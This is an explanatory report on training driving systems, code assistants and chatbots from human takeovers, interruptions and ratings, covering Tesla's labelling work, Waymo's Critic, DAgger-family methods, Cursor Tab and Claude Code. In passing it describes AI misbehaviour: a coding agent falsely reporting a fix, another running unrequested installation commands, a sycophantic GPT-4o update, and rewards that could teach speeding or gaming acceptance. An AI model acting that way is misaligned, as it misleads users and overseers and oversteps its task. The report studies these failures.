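The most detailed account of the current labelling work is a May 2026 Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy, which Carrier Management (2026) republished. They interviewed nine former labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Hundreds of labellers in a Utah office watched video from cars that were using FSD, marked examples of good and bad driving, and passed problems on to engineers. They also drew some bounding boxes, which takes a different skill. Labellers reported seeing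 cars that did not pull over for emergency vehicles, did not give motorcyclists enough room, or did not brake on motorway exits. In one clip, a car hit a concrete wall.

Some teams specialised in particular kinds of failure. Several concentrated on school buses. Another, in Palo Alto, California, reviewed near-misses with pedestrians. Staff nicknamed it the "trauma team", and its members needed special permission to see the footage. Two of the former employees had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians at a crossing and the driver took over at the last second, which is probably the most valuable kind of takeover to a developer.

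Reuters did not see any of the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Managers controlled access to the footage, so labellers saw only the clips Tesla assigned to them, which may not have included the worst. Seven of the nine said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, and one explained, "We have all seen it fail." Their job is to watch footage that Tesla has selected, often because something went wrong in it, so their distrust is to be expected. Their testimony is good evidence that these failures occur and of how Tesla handles them, but it can't show how often they occur per mile.

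### Which failures come first

Tesla has never published how it ranks failures. An obvious method would be to multiply how often a failure happens by how much harm it could do, and then consider how hard it is to fix. A special team for near-misses with pedestrians fits this method well enough, but some other priorities the labellers described don't.

Speeding is the clearest example. Five of the former employees told Reuters that clips regularly showed it and that engineers and their superiors treated it as a low priority. One said that after Tesla introduced "Mad Max", a more aggressive driving mode, cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph. Another had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Tesla may regard speed as the driver's choice, since the driver selects the mode. Takeovers are also a poor way to detect speeding, because many drivers like to go a little over the limit, as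 those in the Porsche study did. Engineers who look first at what makes drivers intervene will therefore tend to find speeding late, even if it is common and dangerous.

Publicity could raise a failure's priority. According to four of the former employees, managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. After one video showed sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting FSD down, Tesla assigned labellers to work on glare. Reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings led to another project. The public can notice problems that no trigger was set to detect, but a failure that looks striking on video may get attention before a worse one that nobody recorded.

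Tesla also did a lot of manual work before public displays. It unveiled its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, at the Warner Bros. studios in October 2024. Two former labellers said that for weeks beforehand, staff drove the prototypes along the route every night from 6 p.m. until dawn, and labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road markings in the video. Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, it spent months filming traffic lights, signs and other features in the service area. In the six months before the launch, the Utah staff doubled to about 300 and worked mainly on Austin.

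It is reasonable to train a car thoroughly on the streets where it will first carry passengers, and Waymo maps each city in detail before starting service there. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that Tesla's software is designed to work anywhere and doesn't need such local preparation. Four of the people Reuters interviewed thought that safely scaling up the robotaxi service could take years. Two large screens in the Utah office showed the number of miles between interventions, which one former employee remembered going "up and down like the stock market".

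### Musk and the VIP drivers

Business Insider reported in July 2024 that Tesla's labellers also gave special attention to video from Musk's own cars and from "VIP" drivers, such as people who post videos of FSD on YouTube. The report drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, and Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* (2024) summarises it. Three workers with direct knowledge described a system that prioritised drivers who were likely to share their experience online and sometimes put their clips in a separate queue. Several labellers said they had worked specifically on routes around the offices of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter. All but one of the sources were anonymous, and Electrek's summary includes no reply from Tesla.

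Some of the workers defended the practice. People who make videos often push the software to its limits, so their clips may contain more unusual failures per hour than a commuter's. Electrek's Fred Lambert thought it also made sense to listen to Musk, because Musk tests the software and gives feedback.

Lambert also pointed out that Musk has told people to watch these videos to see how good FSD is. If Tesla has given those drivers' routes extra attention, the videos will show a better system than most customers have. Lambert had noticed that FSD did worse for him and his friends in Quebec and the north-eastern United States than in the Californian videos, and had attributed this to training data that came mostly from the west coast. That could still be part of the reason, and the interviews include no comparison of performance on VIP and ordinary routes.

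### Fleets without a driver

A robotaxi company can't rely on a driver to notice mistakes, so Waymo uses software to find them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the method. A model called the Critic reviews records of the cars' journeys and flags driving that could have been better. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the driving model on them. It tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone, and releases it only after a separate safety review.

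A large version of the Critic analyses driving in detail but would be too slow for hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo uses its judgements to train a smaller version, which does most of the evaluation. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by August 2026 the Critic was examining millions of miles of road driving a week, and tens of billions in simulation. It checks for breaches of traffic law, safety problems, rough braking and awkward turns. Waymo's engineers can then spend their time on the most complicated cases.

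Unlike amateur supervisors, such a critic applies one standard to every mile. It can flag speeding even if the passenger is enjoying it, and its judgements aren't affected by fatigue or a frightening corner. But nobody demonstrates what the car should have done, so Waymo has to generate the alternative itself. The critic can also flag only what it can recognise as bad. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Yet the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots. If that model has never learned what a certain kind of obstacle looks like, the car could drive too close to it and the Critic could fail to flag the error.

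Reports from people are a partial check on this. Waymo lists feedback from riders and local communities alongside the Critic as a source of things to improve, but doesn't say how many reports it gets or how it weighs them. Riders will notice a jerky stop or a bad drop-off point, but Waymo will only hear from a cyclist whom the car passed too closely if the cyclist complains.

Remote staff could provide another signal, though there is less information about it. In Tesla's Austin service, some safety monitors watched remotely and could take control, and labellers in Utah could see these takeovers in the videos. They are much like takeovers by a driver, except that the monitors are paid to watch. Neither of Waymo's posts mentions remote assistance, in which staff outside the car help it with a situation it can't resolve, so it is unclear whether Waymo uses these episodes to find failures.

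Waymo, like Tesla, checks fixes in generated scenes. A simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced in February can start with a real event, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, and continue with artificial images from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. Waymo's accounts of all this are plausible and fairly detailed, but they come from Waymo alone and don't include an error rate for the Critic. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, saw the first account as an attempt to build trust after several incidents in which pets died.

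### The privacy cost of the footage

Every method in this section except the purely automatic ones ends with a person watching video from somebody's car. Sometimes only private video is useful. Autopilot once had difficulty backing out of garages, where shadows and garden hoses caused errors. To fix this, Tesla had labellers mark objects in videos from inside customers' garages, and it eventually solved the problem.

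Nine former employees told Reuters that groups of Tesla staff shared customers' recordings on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*, The National, 2023). One described a video of a naked man approaching a car. Another described a clip of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle, which spread through the office in San Mateo, California. Labellers also turned recordings of dogs and funny road signs into jokes to relieve boredom. Managers sometimes cracked down on the sharing in public channels, but it continued in private chats.

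Tesla's privacy notice promised customers that recordings from the cameras would be anonymous, with no link to the owner or the car. However, according to seven former employees, their software could show where a recording was made. An engineer can use the location to find a badly marked intersection. If a clip was recorded inside a garage, however, the location is probably the owner's home address, so removing the owner's name from the file does little to make it anonymous.

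Reuters could not obtain any of the shared images or establish how common the practice was and whether it was still going on. It contacted more than 300 former employees, and just over a dozen agreed to answer questions. Some said they had seen recordings shared only for legitimate work, such as asking a colleague for help. Tesla did not respond. Within days, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023) reported a proposed class action against the company, and *Letter to Tesla on vehicle camera recordings from Senators Markey and Blumenthal* (Markey and Blumenthal, 2023) asked whether its executives had known about the sharing.

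Tesla asks owners for permission before it collects their data, and two of the former employees thought this made the sharing acceptable. But an owner who agrees to help improve the software has not obviously agreed to let staff share recordings as jokes in an office chat, and the child on the bicycle had agreed to neither. Carlo Piltz, a German privacy lawyer, told Reuters that European law would hardly allow staff to circulate recordings for reasons unrelated to the safety or working of the car.

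Better selection and automatic labelling reduce the amount of footage people have to watch, but the remaining clips are no less sensitive, and may be more so, because crashes and near-misses are among those a developer most wants a person to check. Restricting access, as with the team in Palo Alto, is the obvious protection, although one of the former employees told Reuters that the team's clips sometimes reached other teams anyway.

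## How a model learns from corrections

The simplest way to train a driving model on fleet video is imitation learning, in which the model learns to copy selected clips of people driving well. These clips show few of the situations that the model's own driving leads to, so adding more of them fixes this weakness only slowly. Recordings of takeovers can help because they start in those situations.

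### Why copying good driving is not enough

Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car half a metre too close to the kerb. A model trained to copy them will still make small steering errors, and one of those can put the car in that position. The model was trained on few examples like this, so its next error is likely to be larger and to move the car even further from the situations in its training data.

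Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a model chooses a different action from a human expert with probability ε at each step, in the situations that the expert gets into. Suppose also that a step costs at most 1, say 1 for a bad step and 0 for a good one. Over a journey of *T* steps, the model's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

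*T*²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is 10 bad steps.

A rough calculation shows why the limit grows with the square of the journey's length. At each of the 100 steps, the model has a 0.001 chance of making its first mistake, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. About 50 steps remain on average after the first mistake, so the expected number of bad steps is about 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5. This is half the limit, but it grows in the same way, because doubling the journey's length doubles both the number of steps where the first mistake can happen and the average number of steps that follow it.

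Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The model first learns from the expert's driving. Then it drives, and the expert states what he would have done in each situation it reaches. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the model and repeats the process. If the resulting model still differs from the expert with probability ε, but now in the situations that the model itself reaches, the extra cost is at most

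*uT*ε,

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert drives from then on. With *u* = 1 and the other numbers as before, this is 0.1 instead of 10.

The comparison uses the same ε for both limits, although a model may find it harder to match the expert in the odd positions it gets into than on an ordinary road. Also, *u* is small only if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the journey, as a crash does, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's advantage disappears. DAgger also needs many rounds of training, and its full guarantee adds a constant. The figures 10 and 0.1 therefore show how the two limits scale but don't predict how often a real car will err.

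A driver who supervises FSD provides data similar to DAgger's. The car's own driving leads it into a situation, and a takeover records what a person did from there. But DAgger needs the expert's answer at every step, even when the model stays in control, and people are bad at giving it. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that drivers rely on feeling the car respond, and tend to overcorrect when their steering has no effect or only takes effect some of the time.

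### Copying what the driver did next

Kelly and colleagues' solution was to let the human decide when to drive. In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the model drives until the person takes over, and the person drives until she hands control back. Only her driving goes into the training data, as an example for the model to copy. The method assumes that she takes over when the car enters a situation she considers unsafe, and that she recovers well. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

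Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger with a real car on a two-lane road, where it had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles. Over five layouts, the HG-DAgger model had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger model had one collision and left the road once, while the model trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that this is too little driving to support strong statistical conclusions.

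They also used takeovers to set a threshold for the model's doubt, without changing how it drove. The model consisted of several networks, and they measured doubt by how much the networks disagreed. The threshold was the average doubt at the later takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in a situation above this threshold than below it. A developer could use such a threshold to trigger clip uploads.

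However, HG-DAgger doesn't teach a model to avoid the situations that require a correction. When a driver brakes for a van halfway through a left turn, the model can learn from her recording how to recover, but the recording doesn't make it more likely to wait at the line next time. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove in *Expert Intervention Learning* that, in the worst case, a model can copy recoveries perfectly and still "perform arbitrarily poorly" at avoiding the need for them. A company with a large fleet also has recordings of many drivers who did wait for vans, which provide some of the missing examples.

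### Learning from the driving before the takeover

Spencer and colleagues' own method also uses the part of the recording in which the model was driving. The model gives every possible action a cost and picks the cheapest, and training adjusts the costs to fit three rules:

- While the human leaves the car alone, its actions are good enough, so their cost should be below a fixed threshold.
- The last few actions before a takeover are bad, so their cost should be above the threshold.
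- During the takeover, the human's action should cost less than any alternative.

In the left turn, the second rule penalises pulling out in front of the van if "the last few actions" include it. The method assumes that the human intervenes as soon as the driving stops being good enough, and never before.

Spencer and colleagues compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn under the supervision of one person:

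| Method | Steps driven by the human before the car reliably avoided collisions | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Not achieved after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with the least help, so the gap in its training rule did not matter much for safety here. But the car weaved from side to side, because most of its corrective data showed a person swerving away from a wall. The fuller method needed more help but produced steering nearly as smooth as the human's. The test used one corner and one supervisor, whom the researchers had told to be as consistent as possible, so it is weak evidence about driving in traffic. It does show that a model corrected mainly in emergencies may carry emergency behavior into its ordinary driving.

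In simulation, the supervisor's habits also affected how well the model learned. When the simulated expert stepped in at the slightest fault, the model seldom got into the varied situations it could have learned from, and training needed more of the expert's time. When the expert hardly ever stepped in, the model failed to learn. When the expert judged similar situations inconsistently, the model's performance was limited, and more data didn't raise that limit. A fleet with a million supervisors will include all three kinds of supervisor.

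### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A person can often tell that a car is driving badly without being able to demonstrate the best way to recover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Its method assigns a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action, and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to minimize the total penalty rather than copy the driver.

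Only one action receives the penalty, but training can also lower the scores of earlier actions, because reinforcement learning scores an action by all the reward that follows it. If pulling out in front of a van usually leads to a takeover three seconds later, and waiting usually doesn't, pulling out will end up with a lower score than waiting. The data must include both choices so that they can be compared.

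RLIF can learn from a human who doesn't drive well, as long as she intervenes at the right times. In one simulated task, a two-legged figure had to learn to walk from an expert that scored about 20 on a scale where a good controller scores 100. HG-DAgger, which copied this expert, scored 12, while RLIF scored 103. When the interventions came at random moments instead, RLIF scored only 19.

The simulated experts had an advantage over real supervisors because they decided when to intervene by consulting a separate measure of how well the task was going, which could be far better than their own control of the figure. As Luo and colleagues made this measure less accurate, RLIF did worse. They also tried the method with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, with a 100% success rate, and it learned to unfold a cloth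 with a 95% success rate. An operator watching one arm do one task probably times interventions better than a driver does on a commute.

For a car fleet, a rule that penalises every takeover would be crude if a developer used it alone. It would penalise FSD even when an owner took over to back into a parking space. It would also reward anything that prevents a takeover, whether or not it is good driving.

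### Comparing the driver's action with the model's

A takeover also gives the developer two answers to the same situation, one from the driver and one from the model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, use these as a preference pair, a method familiar from chatbots, where the training program learns that one answer is better than another without needing a score for either. If the model gives the driver's action a probability of *p*_d and its own first choice a probability of *p*_m, training reduces

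−log σ(β log(*p*_d / *p*_m) − γ),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are small constants. The quantity falls as the driver's action becomes more likely relative to the model's. Once the driver's action is already the model's first choice, training leaves it alone. The rule assumes that the driver's action was the better one.

To form such pairs, the car has to keep calculating its own choice of action after the driver takes over, much as in shadow mode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends storing the model's proposed motion separately from the actual motion. It also recommends recording the purpose of a correction, because pulling back from danger and showing how to finish a task teach the model different things.

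In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a program in a simulator stood in for the human driver because they had no public set of takeover recordings to use. The program had access to the exact position of every road user. It took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed from the model's by more than a set amount. In each round, the researchers first trained the model to copy the program's actions, as in DAgger, and then trained it on the preference pairs. They tested the trained model on 220 difficult routes that were not in the training data. The driving score combines the distance covered with penalties for infractions, and a route counts as a success if the car finished it on time without a violation.

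| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Copying only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Copying, then preference pairs | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| The same, repeated for four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |
| The expert program itself | 96.25 | 83.49% |

Liu and colleagues say that combining copying with preference pairs helps because copying makes the right action more likely but does little to suppress the wrong one, while preference pairs don't help much if the model can hardly produce the right action. The gains stopped after the fourth round. They attribute this to the underlying model, which could detect traffic lights but not their colour, a problem that no number of takeovers at junctions would have fixed.

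The rise in the success rate from 25% to 41% is large, and it is good evidence that takeovers can improve a driving model when the expert is nearly perfect. But the final model still failed on most of the routes. The expert was also a program that, unlike a real driver, reacts instantly and never takes over just to park, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain with real drivers.

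### Adding practice to corrections

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has tested corrections from people on physical robots, though not on cars. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes two-armed robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and corrections by an operator who takes over remotely.

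A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. RECAP labels an action "positive" if it leaves the robot sufficiently better placed than this network predicted, and "negative" otherwise. The main model trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, RECAP sets the label to "positive". It also labels all human corrections "positive", which Amin and colleagues acknowledge makes sense only if experts always correct well.

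On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, adding data from the robots' own work more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On the box task, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Output per hour dropped after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second.

These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues think that corrections mainly help with large mistakes and with finding solutions that the robot wouldn't try on its own. They don't expect corrections to improve subtler qualities such as speed, partly because taking over is disruptive.

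A robot can fold a T-shirt badly hundreds of times without doing much harm, but a car can't safely practise turning in front of vans outside a simulator. A driving company therefore has to either rely more on corrections than the robotics company Physical Intelligence does or have a very good simulator.

### When silence is not approval

Expert Intervention Learning treats driving without a takeover as good enough, and RLIF gives it the best possible reward. But drivers let many faults pass because they don't notice them, can't react in time or don't mind. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 short stretches of driving contain a mistake, and that drivers take over in 120 of these and in 98 of the 9,800 faultless stretches. Of the 9,782 stretches without a takeover, 80 contain a mistake. That is 0.8%, compared with 2% of all stretches, so in this example the lack of a takeover is decent evidence that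 the car drove well.

Now suppose the mistake is speeding and drivers object to only 10 of the 200 cases. Bad stretches then make up 1.9% of the unchallenged ones, hardly less than before. If training treats every unchallenged stretch as good, the model will learn to speed.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) takes a more careful approach. It models how people decide to intervene, so that both an intervention and its absence count as evidence about the action, without treating either as conclusive. Such a model could in principle learn that a driver's failure to intervene means little when the car is speeding and a lot when it is heading for a wall. But it would have to learn this from data other than the takeovers, such as labels from people who check a sample of the driving where no one intervened.

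### Blaming the right seconds

Any method that penalises the driving before a takeover needs a limit on how far back the penalty goes. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad, about three metres of driving for their small car. They chose this number to match how far ahead the car planned, which was usually much longer than the supervisor's reaction time. In traffic, the delay between mistake and takeover varies widely. A short window can miss the mistake, as with the car in the bus lane, while a long one can also penalise correct driving, such as waiting at the line before pulling out in front of the van.

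*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports simulations in which the intervention came a fixed number of steps late. RLIF's performance deteriorated, while a new method, RIFT, performed well despite the delay, and also despite many false and missing interventions. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) proposes a way to identify which earlier actions led to the takeover without penalising the others too heavily. The method needs some information about the length of the delay, which a car company would have to estimate for each driver or type of situation.

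People don't always intervene because of a mistake at one particular moment. In the experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated one, and they tended to take over when it had stopped making progress. A driver who loses patience with a car that hesitates at a junction does the same. In the experiment, the participant's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, and every participant was less efficient when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task. If this holds for drivers, a model trained on the assumption that the human's action is always better will often learn the wrong behaviour.

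A model's actions can be wrongly credited as well as wrongly blamed. Suppose a developer rewards every action on a trip that ends safely. If the trip was safe because the driver braked for the van, the model's decision to pull out is also rewarded, and training makes that decision more likely. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which deals with robots, avoids this by crediting the outcome only to the model's actions after the human has handed back control. The human's actions still serve as examples for the model to copy.

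*TimelyDAgger* (2026) cites an earlier argument that long interventions fill the data with demonstrations of what the model can already do. For example, if a driver takes over at a junction and then drives the rest of the way home, the developer may get a few seconds of correction and twenty minutes of ordinary driving.

Some of these problems are easier for a large fleet than for a laboratory with one robot. Waiting at the line precedes a few takeovers, but it also occurs in many turns that nobody interrupts, so the occasional unfair penalty should have little effect on the average. Pulling out in front of a van will precede takeovers much more often. Averaging can't correct for habits that most drivers share, such as reacting late or tolerating high speeds.

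### Tesla's unpublished method

Tesla has not published which of these rules it uses, or whether it trains on takeovers in any of these ways. Elluswamy did not explain in his 2025 talk how Tesla uses takeovers in training. Tesla could use the labellers' marks for good and bad driving to choose which clips the model copies, to form preference pairs, or to train a network that scores the driving.

Tesla may also use takeovers only to find difficult scenes, and then train on recordings of other people who handled similar scenes well. Tesla has so many cars that this would often be possible, and it wouldn't matter whether the driver who took over had reacted late or braked too hard. But the training data would include few examples that start from the model's own mistakes, unless Tesla also used the takeover recordings or recreated those mistakes in its simulator.

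## User feedback in code assistants, chatbots and other products

Cursor has published more than Tesla about how it trains on user behaviour. In training Tab, it penalises suggestions that users reject, much as RLIF penalises the action before a takeover. It also rewards suggestions that users accept. This signal has no real equivalent in a car, because a driver who is content with the driving does nothing.

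### Cursor Tab's reward

Jain's simplified reward is 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.35, so Tab should show it. One with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so Tab should show nothing. Cursor could set any other threshold *t* by making the reward 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection, since a suggestion with a chance *p* of acceptance would then have an average reward of *p* − *t*.

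Jain uses 25% only as an example. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out where the threshold should be if the aim is to save the programmer time:

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

Writing time is how long the programmer needs to write the code after rejecting the suggestion, and editing time is how long she needs to fix the suggestion after accepting it. Suppose checking takes 2 seconds, waiting 1, writing 20 and editing 8. The threshold is then (2 + 1)/(20 − 8), or 25%. If the code would take her a minute to write, the threshold drops to 3/52, about 6%, so a suggestion she is unlikely to accept can still be worth showing when it would save a lot of work. In practice, a developer can't easily calculate the threshold for each suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time from the code and did little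 better than guessing the median.

### How Tab learns from the reward

GitHub Copilot's early filter was separate from the model that wrote the code. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a policy gradient method. The policy is the model's rule for choosing an action. For each situation, Tab gives every possible suggestion a probability, including the option of showing nothing, and picks partly at random. Training then changes the model in the direction

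∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ)].

Here *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is what Tab showed, *R* is the reward, π is the probability Tab gave to *a*, and θ is the model's internal settings. *J* is the average reward, E means an average over many cases, and ∇ is the direction to move the settings to raise a quantity fastest.

The training program works out how to change the settings to make a given suggestion more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward. The settings move 0.75 of a step in that direction if the programmer accepted the suggestion, and 0.25 of a step in the opposite direction if she rejected it. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it doesn't move the settings, but it becomes more likely whenever training makes the suggestions less likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

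The formula is valid only for on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model now being trained. Once the settings change, Tab makes different suggestions, and the old responses no longer give the right average. Cursor releases new versions so often because it has to give each one to users before it can take the next training step.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jain doesn't give the underlying rates. If the 28% is a relative increase and both versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They had fewer bad suggestions to ignore, which was Cursor's aim, but the figures don't measure whether they finished their work sooner or wrote better code.

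RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method in another editor, but it doesn't settle this either. RLinf's developers didn't have enough users, so they had a language model score the suggestions instead. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which is evidence that the training technique can raise a score but little evidence of how programmers would respond. The system's rejection signal is also crude, because the editor plug-in reports a rejection whenever the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if she was only answering a colleague's question.

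### What an accepted suggestion shows

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends partly on what she is doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they were doing when each suggestion appeared. A model predicted acceptance correctly in 62% of cases without these labels and in 84% with them. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because she is reading documentation, just as a driver may take over from a car that is driving well because he is nervous. Neither the code assistant nor the car normally records the reason.

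Rewarding acceptance also favours short suggestions. Suppose an assistant can write a five-line function, and each line independently has an 80% chance of being right, so the whole function has about a 33% chance. An assistant rewarded only for acceptance does better by offering one line at a time, even if the programmer would prefer the whole function.

Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on Copilot data to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and used the model's predictions to select how much of each solution to show, from the first word or symbol to the whole thing. When at least one line was already in place, this method selected no more than the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it selected only the first word or symbol. The researchers warn that Copilot's own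 suggestions may have been short, which could have exaggerated the model's bias toward short suggestions.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, Copilot's developers originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also count the characters that programmers accept and keep, which helps them detect code that is accepted but soon deleted. GitHub reports that a new model raised this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version of the new training favoured long suggestions so strongly that the model added too many comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary ones.

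### Thumbs and side-by-side choices in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and are sometimes asked to choose the better of two answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses this feedback when deciding whether to release a new model. OpenAI gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of people, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

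Noise in user feedback is less of a problem when comparing two versions of a model than when training one. OpenAI doesn't need to know whether any single thumbs-down was fair, because mistaken presses have little effect on the comparison if they are equally common in both groups. But a comparison can't remove users' bias towards something that one version does more than the other. If the new version sounds more confident but is no more accurate, users who like confidence and can't check the answers will rate it higher.

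A side-by-side choice also avoids the problem that some people rate more strictly than others, because each person judges both answers by the same standard. It resembles the preference pairs that TakeAD forms from takeovers, but in TakeAD one of the two actions comes from the person who took over, whereas in ChatGPT both answers come from a model. If both answers are wrong, the user can only say which is better.

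OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful and writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, as it did in the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

### Interrupting a coding agent

A coding agent is the closest software equivalent of a car on FSD. It edits files and runs commands by itself while a person watches, and the person can stop it at any moment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often users interrupt the company's agent, Claude Code. New users, with about 10 sessions behind them, interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

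Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but this does not mean that it works worse for them. They also let it act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. According to Anthropic, beginners approve each action in advance and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks. A developer comparing two versions by their interruptions should therefore compare users with similar experience, tasks and settings.

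Interventions can become less frequent as a system improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also had Claude, the model behind the agent, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
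|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The last three need not involve any failure. The first combines corrections with missing context, which a developer should keep apart. A correction means that the agent got something wrong, whereas the agent may have had no way of knowing the missing context, such as a plan the user had never mentioned. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, makes this distinction. It counts a user's message as pushback if the user corrects the agent, stops it early, or changes course because of what it did, but not if the user only adds information the agent could not have had.

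What a user says when pushing back affects how much a developer can learn from it. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects examples from real sessions. In one, the user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked, which comes close to supplying the right answer. In another, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing the feature was still broken. A third user asked for a change to a README file, the introductory document of a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. A developer can learn from this that installing things was wrong, but the user added nothing about what the file should have contained.

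Some evidence links the number of corrections to an agent's quality. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, and found that better agents needed far fewer corrections. But the simulated user could not interrupt an agent mid-turn, and the tasks had clear goals, so the result may not apply to people who stop an agent because they are impatient or have changed their minds.

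Approving an action is much weaker evidence than interrupting one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most requests were probably for harmless commands, but Anthropic thinks many users were approving by reflex. Since August 2026, Claude Code on most subscription plans no longer asks for permission at every step by default, so there are fewer approvals to learn from. The interruption rates above predate this change and may no longer hold.

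### Rephrased requests to Alexa

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's voice assistant Alexa learned from customers' corrections. When Alexa misheard a request as "play maj and dragons" and couldn't find the artist, some customers tried again with "play imagine dragons". Amazon used these second attempts to correct the first ones, without anyone labelling them.

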